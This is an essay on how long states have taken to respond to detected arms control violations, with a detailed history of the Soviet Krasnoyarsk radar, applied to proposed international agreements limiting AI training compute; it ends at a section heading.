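# How long states have taken to respond to detected arms control violations, and what that means for agreements on AI training

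## Detection, findings and responses in arms control

When a state breaks an arms control agreement and another party finds out, months or years usually pass before anyone does something that ends the breach. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* that an American spy satellite detected a huge new radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in July 1983. American officials held that it broke a 1972 treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded the point in October 1989, more than six years later, according to the newspaper's *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

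Training a large AI model takes months. Researchers have proposed agreements under which states would limit such training, and the proposals borrow many of their verification methods from nuclear arms control, including inspectors and satellites. If states respond to violations as slowly as they have in arms control, a state could finish a prohibited training run and keep the model while the other parties were still arguing over the evidence. How serious this risk is depends on what counts as delay.

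### The terms, with an invented case

Suppose that states A and B have a treaty banning a type of missile, and that B cheats.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Conduct that breaks an obligation under an agreement in force, whether or not the state admits it | January 2030: B starts building the missile |
| First sign | The earliest evidence in a government's or agency's hands that later proves to concern the violation | March 2031: A's satellite photographs an unfamiliar launcher |
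| Detection | The point at which a government or agency judges, internally, that a violation is probably under way | January 2032: A's analysts conclude that B is probably cheating |
| Formal finding | An official statement by a government or agency that a violation has occurred | July 2033: A accuses B in public |
| Effective response | Action that ends the violation or cancels the advantage it gave | January 2036: under pressure from A, B destroys the missiles |
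| Detection lag | Time from the start of the violation to its detection | Two years |
| Response lag | Time from detection to an effective response | Four years |

In 2034 A also imposes sanctions. These are a response, but B keeps its missiles, so the response lag continues until 2036. If B had still held them on the last date anyone checked, the case would be unresolved, and an observer would know only a minimum for the response lag.

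The response lag starts at detection because governments choose when to announce what they know. If it started at the announcement, a government that withheld its evidence for five years and acted a month after announcing it would look quick. But detection is much harder to date than a formal finding, because it happens in secret and outsiders often have to reconstruct the date from later testimony or leaks.

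The end point can also be disputed. In 1979 the Carter administration assured the Senate that every Soviet activity it had questioned under existing treaties had either stopped or, after further information, was no longer a concern. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under President Reagan, told the Los Angeles Times that Carter's officials had resolved their worries "by accepting what has been done in violation of the treaties." If Perle was right, some cases that look closed never received an effective response.

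A long response lag does harm only if it exceeds the response window, the time within which a response must take effect to prevent the violator from keeping its gain. The response lag for the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar was six years, but the response window was long. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency while the radar was being built, said that Soviet violations had not yet hurt American security, and the Soviet Union never finished the radar or put it into operation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of two countries that agree to pause AI development, divides the lag into a detection delay and an implementation delay. In the model, the leading country responds to cheating by resuming its own work. The pause protects the leader only if the follower needs more time to catch up than the two delays combined, or than the remainder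 of the agreed pause if that is shorter.

### The agreements

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, restricted defenses against long-range nuclear missiles so that each country's retaliatory missiles could still get through. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* reprints the text. Each party could defend two areas, later one, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles in each. A large radar deep inside a country could direct interceptors across a whole region, so Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of the national territory, facing outward. The treaty also set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body where the two governments could raise questions about compliance, and it let either party withdraw on six months'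 notice.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, between the same two countries, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whatever warhead they carried. The parties had three years to destroy the longer-range missiles and 18 months to destroy the shorter-range ones, and they could not produce or flight-test new ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, describes the inspections in *INF Treaty*. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first and 10 a year by the end, and could keep monitors permanently outside one missile plant in the other country. These inspection rights ended in May 2001, but the treaty ran until August 2019, so for its last 18 years each side depended on what it could see from outside.

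The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, has far more members. It divides them into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all others. The treaty text, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA) on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, bars the non-nuclear states from making or acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. A member may leave after giving the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice.

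Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find, using seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the objective stated in the governing document, "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material." This objective doesn't specify how quickly anyone should respond after detection. An optional supplement, the Additional Protocol, extends the search to undeclared activities. It lets the IAEA visit most places on 24 hours' notice, and buildings on a site it is already inspecting on as little as two hours' notice. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025.

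All three treaties provide more oversight than most arms control agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide, and nearly 40 percent provide none. The delays in the best documented cases therefore occurred under agreements that at least gave states a way to raise a complaint.

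### Who watches

Governments do most of the monitoring themselves. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, radars and signals interception with which a state observes another without entering its territory. The ABM Treaty relied on them entirely. It forbade each party to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal things from them, though it never defined "national technical means".

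Satellites can show where a radar stands and which way it faces when skies are clear. The Los Angeles Times blamed cloud and the long Arctic night for the late discovery of the radar at Krasnoyarsk, which had been under construction for several years. The same article pointed out that cruise missiles with ranges of 300 and 3,000 miles look identical from orbit, which is a problem for a treaty that defines the missiles it bans by their range.

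Inspectors can answer some of the questions that satellites leave open, but only at sites they are allowed to enter and only while they are there. To find secret sites, they need a lead. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites. Human informants therefore matter even where the formal system consists of seals and ledgers.

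Baker judges nuclear verification fairly favorably. The strongest system for each type of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, and it caught the few serious attempts to cheat that came to light. Weaker predecessors did worse. IAEA safeguards built around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Violations that nobody noticed would not appear in this record. Baker also studied verification rather than response, so a system could count as successful even if the violations it caught continued for a decade.

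### Who can act

Under a treaty between two countries, the injured party has to act for itself. It can complain in the joint commission, though Perle objected that "the SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and "the problem is violations." It can hold back something the violator wants, or match the violation, as some Pentagon officials wanted to do in the 1980s with "offsetting violations." It can also leave the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that the United States threatened to declare a "material breach" when Soviet negotiators in Geneva refused to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. That declaration would have prepared the legal ground for abandoning the treaty. Leaving may cancel the violator's advantage, but it also frees the violator from the rule.

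Responses to NPT violations go through the IAEA and the UN Security Council. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report noncompliance, the agency's word for a breach of a safeguards agreement, to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach "forthwith" and reports the matter to the Security Council, a step known as referral. The Statute sets no fixed deadline for any of these steps. It does not define noncompliance either, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, stresses that the Board, which decides whether noncompliance has occurred, is a political body. The Board can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of materials, and recommend that the agency suspend a persistent offender's membership rights, but a government that has decided to build a bomb can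 tolerate all of these penalties.

The Security Council can do much more, including imposing sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Iran is the current example. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on June 12, 2025, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The Board did not refer Iran to the Council until September 9, 2026, almost 15 months after the finding, when a second resolution passed by 23 votes to 3. Murphy (2026), reporting the vote for Reuters in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, judged concrete action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China are allies of Iran and hold vetoes. The only forceful action came from two governments acting outside the formal procedure.

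### What an agreement on AI training would forbid

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run sets those numbers through continuous computation on many specialized chips. The system processes data, measures its errors, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

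Most proposals would limit that quantity. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats an agreement as a ceiling on the computation that may go into training a model, and notes that AI would keep improving under the ceiling through better data and algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, provide a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, each took four or five times as much computation to train. A covert training run is one that a party hides from the others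 in breach of such rules.

To make hiding harder, the draft also forbids anyone to gather more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored buildings. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and longer in practice because real runs never use the hardware's full speed. Ten thousand chips would need a little over a day. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, with smaller sites likely to escape notice. A run that breaches the 10^24 FLOP ceiling could therefore be over in days. Runs that last months are much larger and need buildings that are hard to conceal.

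These plans would detect violations by familiar means. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven rely on inspectors, six on satellites and five on protection for whistleblowers. But a satellite image of a data center does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions, much as an image of a missile does not show its range. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

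Proposed responses also resemble existing practice. In most of the literature that Finke reviews, a violation would lead to sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The exception is a scheme in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI hardware and can stop it by withholding them. This might shorten the response lag to almost nothing, but Finke does not count on it being available. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China at first make up the governing council, and either can veto the decisions of its technical body, so the council could face the same difficulty that the Security Council has with Iran.

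No agreement on AI training exists, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one is missing. No state has therefore ever detected a covert training run in breach of a treaty. Every figure for AI is an inference that compares the length of companies' legal training runs with the time governments took to respond to violations involving radars, missiles and reactors.

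## The stages of delay after detection, and theories of why they last

A government that suspects a violation has several different jobs to do before the violation ends. Its analysts must become convinced that the suspicion is right. Someone has to raise the matter with the violator. The government then has to decide what to say officially, choose a countermeasure and wait for it to work. In the invented case of states A and B, the sequence might run like this, if A first complained privately in September 2032 and adopted its sanctions in March 2034:

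| Stage | Begins with | Ends with | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The first sign | Detection | March 2031 to January 2032: 10 months |
| Confrontation | Detection | A complaint to the violator | January to September 2032: 8 months |
| Formal finding | The complaint | An official statement | September 2032 to July 2033: 10 months |
| Decision | The official statement | The choice of a countermeasure | July 2033 to March 2034: 8 months |
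| Effect | The choice of a countermeasure | An effective response | March 2034 to January 2036: 22 months |

Recognition comes before detection, so it counts toward the detection lag. The other four stages make up the four-year response lag. Governments sometimes take these stages out of order, for instance by accusing a rival in public before complaining in private. If a countermeasure fails, the government has to decide again. A's sanctions failed, so its last 22 months include a second decision.

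In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) divides verification into five components: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. The first four concern how a country establishes whether a violation has occurred, and resolution covers everything afterwards, from the complaint to the outcome. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American research institute, agreed with the disarmament specialist Patricia Lewis that verification has historically worked much better than enforcement.

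### Where the time goes

Recognition is slow when the evidence is ambiguous. Analysts sort images and intercepted signals, judge which are reliable and compare one source with another. More data can make this harder if it conflicts with what they already have, and Woolf expects some uncertainty to remain after any analysis. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation, and they may have reasons to hope that it doesn't. *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger 1987), a lecture at the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives a British example. In 1936 Germany began building the battleship Bismarck, supposedly within the limits of a naval agreement it had signed with Britain the year before. The German section of British naval intelligence found that the official figures were not technically credible. Its superiors, who had a stake in the agreement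 after the negotiations, took the German admiral's word instead. The ship exceeded the limit by 20 percent.

A government that is convinced of a violation may still keep quiet to protect its sources. A detailed complaint can reveal to the violator which satellite, agent or intercepted channel exposed the violation, but a vague one is easy to deny. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson showing that states hesitate to reveal a violation when doing so would expose their intelligence capabilities and sacrifice a future military advantage.

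A state may also avoid confronting a violator because it wants something else from it. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar after an accidental explosion. Measurements there showed that the ship was at least 10 percent heavier than the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed. With this strong evidence, Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence considered a protest. But Britain was trying to improve relations with Italy and bring it into a new naval treaty, and the navy's official historian, whom Ranger quotes, records that after much talk the committee did nothing.

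If the accused state denies a violation, the accusing government has to show which obligation the state broke. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate a missile called the SS-23. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own SS-23s, and the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them. None of the three was a party to the treaty. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), an obligation that negotiators might have thought quite clear was now open to argument. Vague wording lets the parties adopt new monitoring technology, as Krass points out in a 1985 book for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, but it also gives an accused state more to dispute.

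Lawyers must then ask how serious the breach is. Ifft (2014), writing for Deep Cuts, an international group of arms control specialists, contrasts mistakes by field commanders who don't know an agreement's details with a "material breach", which under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties affects the treaty's object and purpose. Governments have reason to use the term carefully, since a material breach can give other parties grounds to leave the treaty. Such legal distinctions have frustrated critics such as Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, who complained in 1983 that the debate over Soviet violations was full of quibbling over "technical and legalistic trivia".

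States take longer to decide on a countermeasure when allies have to agree. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied four cases: Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. They conclude that two-party agreements are generally easier to enforce than those with many parties. In the 1920s Germany exploited differences between Britain, which had some sympathy for German complaints about the treaty, and France, which wanted strict enforcement. America's allies doubted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was serious, and Koch and colleagues think it extremely doubtful that those allies would have insisted for six years on its removal if they had been parties to the ABM Treaty.

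In three of the four cases, the violator also cared more about continuing the violation than the other parties cared about stopping it. Britain and France, for example, had grown tired of enforcing Versailles by 1927. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and Koch and colleagues concede that theirs might be a skewed sample because all four involve noncompliance.

Legislatures can make part of the decision in advance. In the 1930s the US Congress authorized new battleships if the president determined that another party to the 1936 naval treaty had begun building replacements. Franklin Roosevelt did so, and the navy built two ships. Ranger offers this as a model for later treaties. The condition turned a political choice into a question of fact, although a battleship still took years to build.

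Countermeasures take effect some time after the decision to adopt them, partly because construction is slow. Sanctions also take time to hurt, and a violator can use that time to make small concessions. Germany, Iraq and North Korea all responded to discovery with partial compliance, which gave the other parties a reason to wait. Koch and colleagues found that the threat of military action may have been the most effective inducement in these cases, though governments carried out an invasion only against Iraq.

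### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, foresaw much of this before most of the agreements existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator also expects the consequences to outweigh the gain. He examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it.

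A year later Iklé developed the argument in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs*. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) summarizes and quotes the article. Iklé expected little from world opinion, "because memory is so short." He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would be hard to keep up and unlikely to succeed without military measures behind them.

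Restorative measures have a different weakness, which is that a cheater can gain from a violation without risking a loss. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose that a hidden missile force is worth 10 units to a cheater, and that restoration takes away exactly 10. If nobody notices the missiles, the cheater gains 10. If somebody does, it ends up with nothing, just as it would have by complying.

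To deter such a cheater, the expected loss has to be larger than the gain. If the gain is G, the loss is L, and the cheater suffers the loss with probability p, cheating yields G − pL on average, which is negative only if L is greater than G/p. With a gain of 10 and an 80 percent chance of detection followed by certain punishment, the loss must exceed 12.5. If the injured party punishes only half of the violations it detects, p falls to 40 percent and the loss must exceed 25. Halving the chance of a response therefore weakens deterrence as much as halving the chance of detection. Delay weakens it further, because a cheater that keeps its missiles for four years before restoration comes out ahead even when caught.

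Punitive measures can impose a loss of the required size, but they also hurt the injured party. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice" in which the injured party must spend more on defense and risk a more intense arms race. A government usually signs an arms control agreement to avoid both. It may also have long-term policies that seem "more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". On this account, the injured party can reasonably decide every month to delay, because the sacrifice is immediate and the benefit, a reputation for punishing cheats, comes later if at all.

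Iklé was reasoning with few cases to go on. The article dealt almost entirely with a nuclear test ban that did not yet exist.

### Forty years later

By 2001 the theory could be compared with a record. Roberts, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center in Virginia, reviewed nine changes since Iklé's article. Several should have made responses quicker. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own commissions or inspectors. Governments had learned more about when sanctions work. The most serious violators were now isolated states rather than a rival superpower, so military action against them no longer risked a nuclear war between superpowers.

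Other changes had the opposite effect. Most members of a large treaty face no danger from any particular violation, so they take little interest in it. Middle Eastern governments paid little attention to North Korea's nuclear program, for example, and East Asian governments paid little to Iraq's weapons.

American evidence had also lost credibility. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many friendly governments. The Clinton administration could not persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan had anything to do with weapons. This lost credibility mattered more because, according to The Foreign Service Journal, no other country formally assessed whether its treaty partners were complying, so allies usually had only an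 American finding to accept or reject. Roberts adds that some allies must have found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in punishing anyone. If so, better evidence would shorten the delay less than one might hope.

Iklé had hardly considered the UN Security Council, but it behaved much as his pessimism would suggest. Its members agreed in 1991 that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons, and they supported the inspectors for some years before some of the permanent members began to put renewed oil trade first. Roberts found few examples of restored compliance except after a change of regime, as in Russia, and concluded that "the problem itself has changed hardly at all." That conclusion rests heavily on Iraq and North Korea, the two hardest cases of the time.

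### Nitze's standard

American officials needed a way to tell the Senate whether a treaty was verifiable enough to sign. Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the INF negotiations opened in 1981, described the usual test in a December 1987 speech, which is filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). If the other side moved beyond the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, Nitze wanted the United States to "detect such violations in time to respond as necessary" and so deny the violator the benefit of cheating. The time to detect the violation plus the time to respond must therefore be shorter than the time the violation takes to become militarily significant.

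Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles. But he argued that it could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, and that without this work the missiles would not be a significant force. According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he told the Senate that a hidden force would cost the Soviet Union a great deal and become steadily less reliable. His argument depends on missiles needing years of visible support before an army can rely on them.

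The standard allows a government to take its time responding to smaller violations, but does not require it to ignore them. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, expect that both sides would demand explanations for those violations as well.

Nitze said a good deal about detection in his speech but almost nothing about the response, which he took for granted. Ranger had attacked this assumption a month earlier, comparing verification without a plan for enforcement to laws without police. Two years' warning does little good if a government needs four years to act. A treaty could therefore appear to meet Nitze's test and still fail it, for any of the reasons Iklé gave.

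### Why states accept monitoring that leaves doubt

The United States had not insisted on more intrusive inspection, although it seems likely to speed up recognition and make denial harder. Nitze explained in the same speech that only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, could offer any hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, and that the administration did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil.

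Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control involves a transparency-security trade-off. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect violations, but the same information can help an adversary in a war. To prove that it has not deployed a banned weapon at its bases, a state may have to disclose where the bases are, which gives the other side a list of targets. Vaynman notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component and that both governments quietly accepted this. If a small increase in inspection exposes serious weaknesses, states will prefer an arms race to an agreement. They can avoid the trade-off only when each side can already detect violations from outside, as with large objects visible to satellites.

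The trade-off is likely to be harshest for technology, such as AI data centers, whose many civilian and military uses look alike. Inspectors then have to look closely to tell a permitted activity from a forbidden one, and in doing so they learn much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

Agreements that states sign therefore tend to include too little monitoring to settle every question. When one state suspects another of a violation, it often has satellite pictures that show part of the activity and secret intelligence it would rather not reveal. The accused state can deny everything and refuse access that the treaty doesn't require. So some of the doubt that slows recognition and the formal finding results from the monitoring limits that states negotiated in the treaty.

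Technology may ease the problem. Researchers studying nuclear warheads have developed information barriers, which filter out sensitive design data during an inspection, and "zero-knowledge" methods, which can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. Vaynman cautions that the inspected state also needs proof that a device collects only what the parties agreed. This proof can require disclosing how the device works, which may help a cheater defeat it.

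### The case for taking time

Some of the delay may be deliberate and wise. A government that acts before it is sure may accuse an innocent party, and one that abandons a treaty over a minor breach loses the treaty's other benefits. Krass, in the SIPRI book, says verification has two purposes, deterring violations and building confidence that the parties are complying, and warns that the two can conflict. For example, a public accusation might help deter violations but destroy that confidence.

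The record of the American and Russian commissions offers some support for patience. Most of the questions that reach them are technical, and the parties settle them with an explanation or an adjusted procedure. According to Podvig and Woolf, the two countries also resolved a more serious dispute in the 2000s, over a new Russian missile with several warheads. They judge that the United States did not need to take specific steps to deny the Soviet Union the benefit of the Krasnoyarsk radar, since it could not have contributed much to a missile defense. But they find that the process works best when both sides want to avoid a quarrel. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that Russia repeatedly denied that its 9M729 missile violated the treaty, although Washington had raised its concerns in meetings since 2013.

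Iraq shows the harm that a wrong judgment can do. After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council resolutions required Iraq to surrender its chemical, biological and nuclear programs and its longer-range missiles. Iraq obstructed the inspectors and destroyed prohibited items without letting them watch, so they could not confirm what it had destroyed. The American and British governments believed that large stocks remained, and they invaded in 2003. Koch and colleagues report that the coalition then found that Iraq had eliminated nearly all of its prohibited weapons, most of them soon after the 1991 war. Two years before the invasion, Roberts had called the Security Council's hesitation over Iraq one of the gravest failures of enforcement. Iraq had broken its duty to account for its weapons, but the weapons posed a much smaller danger than most governments thought.

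Yet waiting improves a judgment only if it brings new access or information. The invasion of Iraq came twelve years after the first resolutions, and the evidence was still unclear because Iraq controlled so much of what the inspectors could see.

Opponents of delay can cite Germany's rearmament. Hitler's government broke the Versailles limits in secret for two years, then openly renounced them in 1935. Britain and France only objected. Koch and colleagues argue that these unresolved violations contributed significantly to the outbreak of the Second World War. In the Deep Cuts paper, Ifft concludes more generally that governments need to deal with compliance problems quickly, and says the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification.

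The danger of a false accusation justifies taking time over recognition and the formal finding, but not leaving all planning of countermeasures until afterwards. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and choose their responses before they sign. They admit that this is especially hard in agreements with many parties, and that politicians may not want to be seen preparing for a partner to cheat. Such planning would shorten the decision stage without hurrying the analysts. It would not help against a violation that achieves its purpose before the analysts finish. In that case, the other parties would have to act on doubtful evidence or let the violator keep its gain.

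## The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, 1983 to 1990

The radar near Krasnoyarsk gave American analysts better evidence than most violations do, because satellite pictures showed where it stood and which way it faced. Almost seven years still passed between the first pictures and the first signs of demolition.

### Why the site was illegal

Early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. The site was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border, according to *National Security Decision Directive 313*, President Reagan's 1988 instructions to American negotiators. The antenna faced northeast, across 4,600 kilometers of Soviet territory.

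However, the treaty made an exception for some large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish. Either party could put one anywhere if it tracked objects in space or helped to verify agreements. Soviet officials said Krasnoyarsk was a space-tracking station. Photographs alone couldn't establish the radar's purpose, so the two governments began to argue about its engineering.

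*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985), a Washington Times article based on a leaked secret report, describes the first American-Soviet exchange about the radar, in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, asked the Soviet side to stop building until the two sides had resolved the dispute. Viktor Starodubov, the Soviet commissioner, called the charge groundless and said the radar would track the flights and landings of manned spacecraft. Ellis answered that a radar in that position could not observe Soviet spacecraft entering orbit or landing. It also looked like other radars that Soviet officials had described as early-warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. According to the 1988 instructions, the antenna's tilt also suited it to watching the horizon, as an early-warning radar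 must, rather than space.

The Americans were right about the radar's purpose. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to extend its early-warning network. The government chose the inland site to save money. In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the arms control specialist Michael Krepon relies on the account of two former Soviet experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. According to them, a legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. After much internal debate, Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the decision toward Krasnoyarsk, with space tracking as the cover story.

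### From detection to a private concession

Construction had been under way for two to four years when a satellite found the radar in July 1983. *Soviet ABM Breakout*, a press article in the CIA's files, put the figure at two years, while the Los Angeles Times later dated the start to about 1979. The first sign and detection came at almost the same time, since American officials began raising the radar with Moscow that same month.

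In a report to Congress on January 23, 1984, the administration formally concluded that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). In a second report, which the Reagan Library (1985) dates to February 1, 1985, it dropped the qualification and cited the radar's siting, orientation and capability. Reagan did not explain the change in his covering letter.

Soviet officials conceded the point among themselves less than two years later. Vitaly Katayev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry, wrote in a reference note on December 24, 1986, that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced into the country. The National Security Archive, an American research group, has published the note. In public, Soviet officials continued to call the radar a space-tracking station for almost three more years.

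American pressure grew in 1987. In February the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution calling on the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar, according to the Reagan Library (1987). In September Soviet officials let three members of Congress and several staff members into the site. The Los Angeles Times (1987) traced the visit to contacts between Soviet scientists and an American environmental group. The visitors stayed for almost four hours and filmed empty interiors. Anthony Battista, a congressional staff member whom The Christian Science Monitor's *Radar enigma* called the most knowledgeable of them, thought the radar was most likely meant for early warning and would be only marginally efficient at it. His judgment contradicted the Soviet cover story, but it gave little support to Americans who believed the radar would direct interceptors.

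The Soviet Union stopped construction the following month, in October 1987. A 1989 newspaper report gives the date as October 1988, but that must be wrong, because American memoranda from July 1988 already discuss the halt.

### The countercharges about Greenland and England

Moscow also objected to two American radars, a new phased-array radar in service at Thule in Greenland and another under construction at Fylingdales in England. In November 1987 six senior officials, including Shevardnadze, signed a paper for the Soviet leadership, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). They argued that both radars broke Article VI because they stood outside American territory, and proposed that each side mothball its radars and drop its claims. As a "last resort", they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed not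 to withdraw from the treaty for ten years.

The complaint had some basis in the treaty's text. Nitze and Timbie quote Article VI(b) in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*. The article refers to the edge of a party's "national territory", and neither Greenland nor England is American territory. Washington replied that it was modernizing radars that were already there when the treaty was signed. The clause applies to radars deployed "in the future" but does not specify whether a new type of radar on an old site counts as a future deployment.

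The countercharge gave Soviet diplomats something to trade, but Reagan instructed the American delegation to reject any such trade. Soviet officials left the countercharge out of their July 1988 offer, brought it back in October, and were still pressing it when they admitted their own violation a year later.

### What Washington considered in 1988

The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and one was due by October 1988. Reagan therefore had to decide whether to declare the radar a material breach. Powell explained in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that the United States, having already found a violation, could respond in any way the treaty allowed, but had to declare a material breach to suspend some or all of the treaty. Twenty senators had written to urge Reagan to declare a material breach.

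The president's advisers argued about the declaration for 43 minutes on July 6, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, wanted it because, he said, verification was worthless without compliance. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, wanted it too. He was unimpressed by the halt in construction and compared the Soviet Union to a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again. William Burns, who would lead the delegation to the review, wanted permission to threaten a declaration during the review.

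The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed declaring a material breach. John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, thought the existing approach was working, since the Soviet Union had stopped building the radar and hinted that it might dismantle it. Max Kampelman, an arms negotiator, said that the term "material breach" would suggest that the United States intended to leave the treaty, which hardly anyone at the meeting wanted. Whitehead added that the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States to build missile defenses quickly if the treaty collapsed. Nitze expected Moscow to use the procedures of the Vienna Convention to delay the matter for years. General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, said that there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on.

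Five years after detection, nobody had a countermeasure ready, and Carlucci conceded that there should have been one. *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*, written by National Security Council staff just after the meeting, advised Reagan against a declaration partly for this reason. The press would ask what had changed and what the United States meant to do, but nothing had changed and no response was planned. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs might also have to tell Congress that the Chiefs did not consider the unfinished radar militarily significant. The memorandum adds that earlier attempts to get the agencies to agree on responses to Soviet violations had generally failed. Powell, who ran the meeting, admitted that officials had been using the coming review to "kick this can down the road".

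Reagan compromised, and the delegation demanded that the Soviet Union demolish the radar and warned that a declaration might follow, while the Pentagon began a study of possible responses. The review ended on August 31 without agreement. On January 18, 1989, two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary, as quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, "We do not have time to change that to a 'Material Breach.'"

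### How the Soviet position gave way

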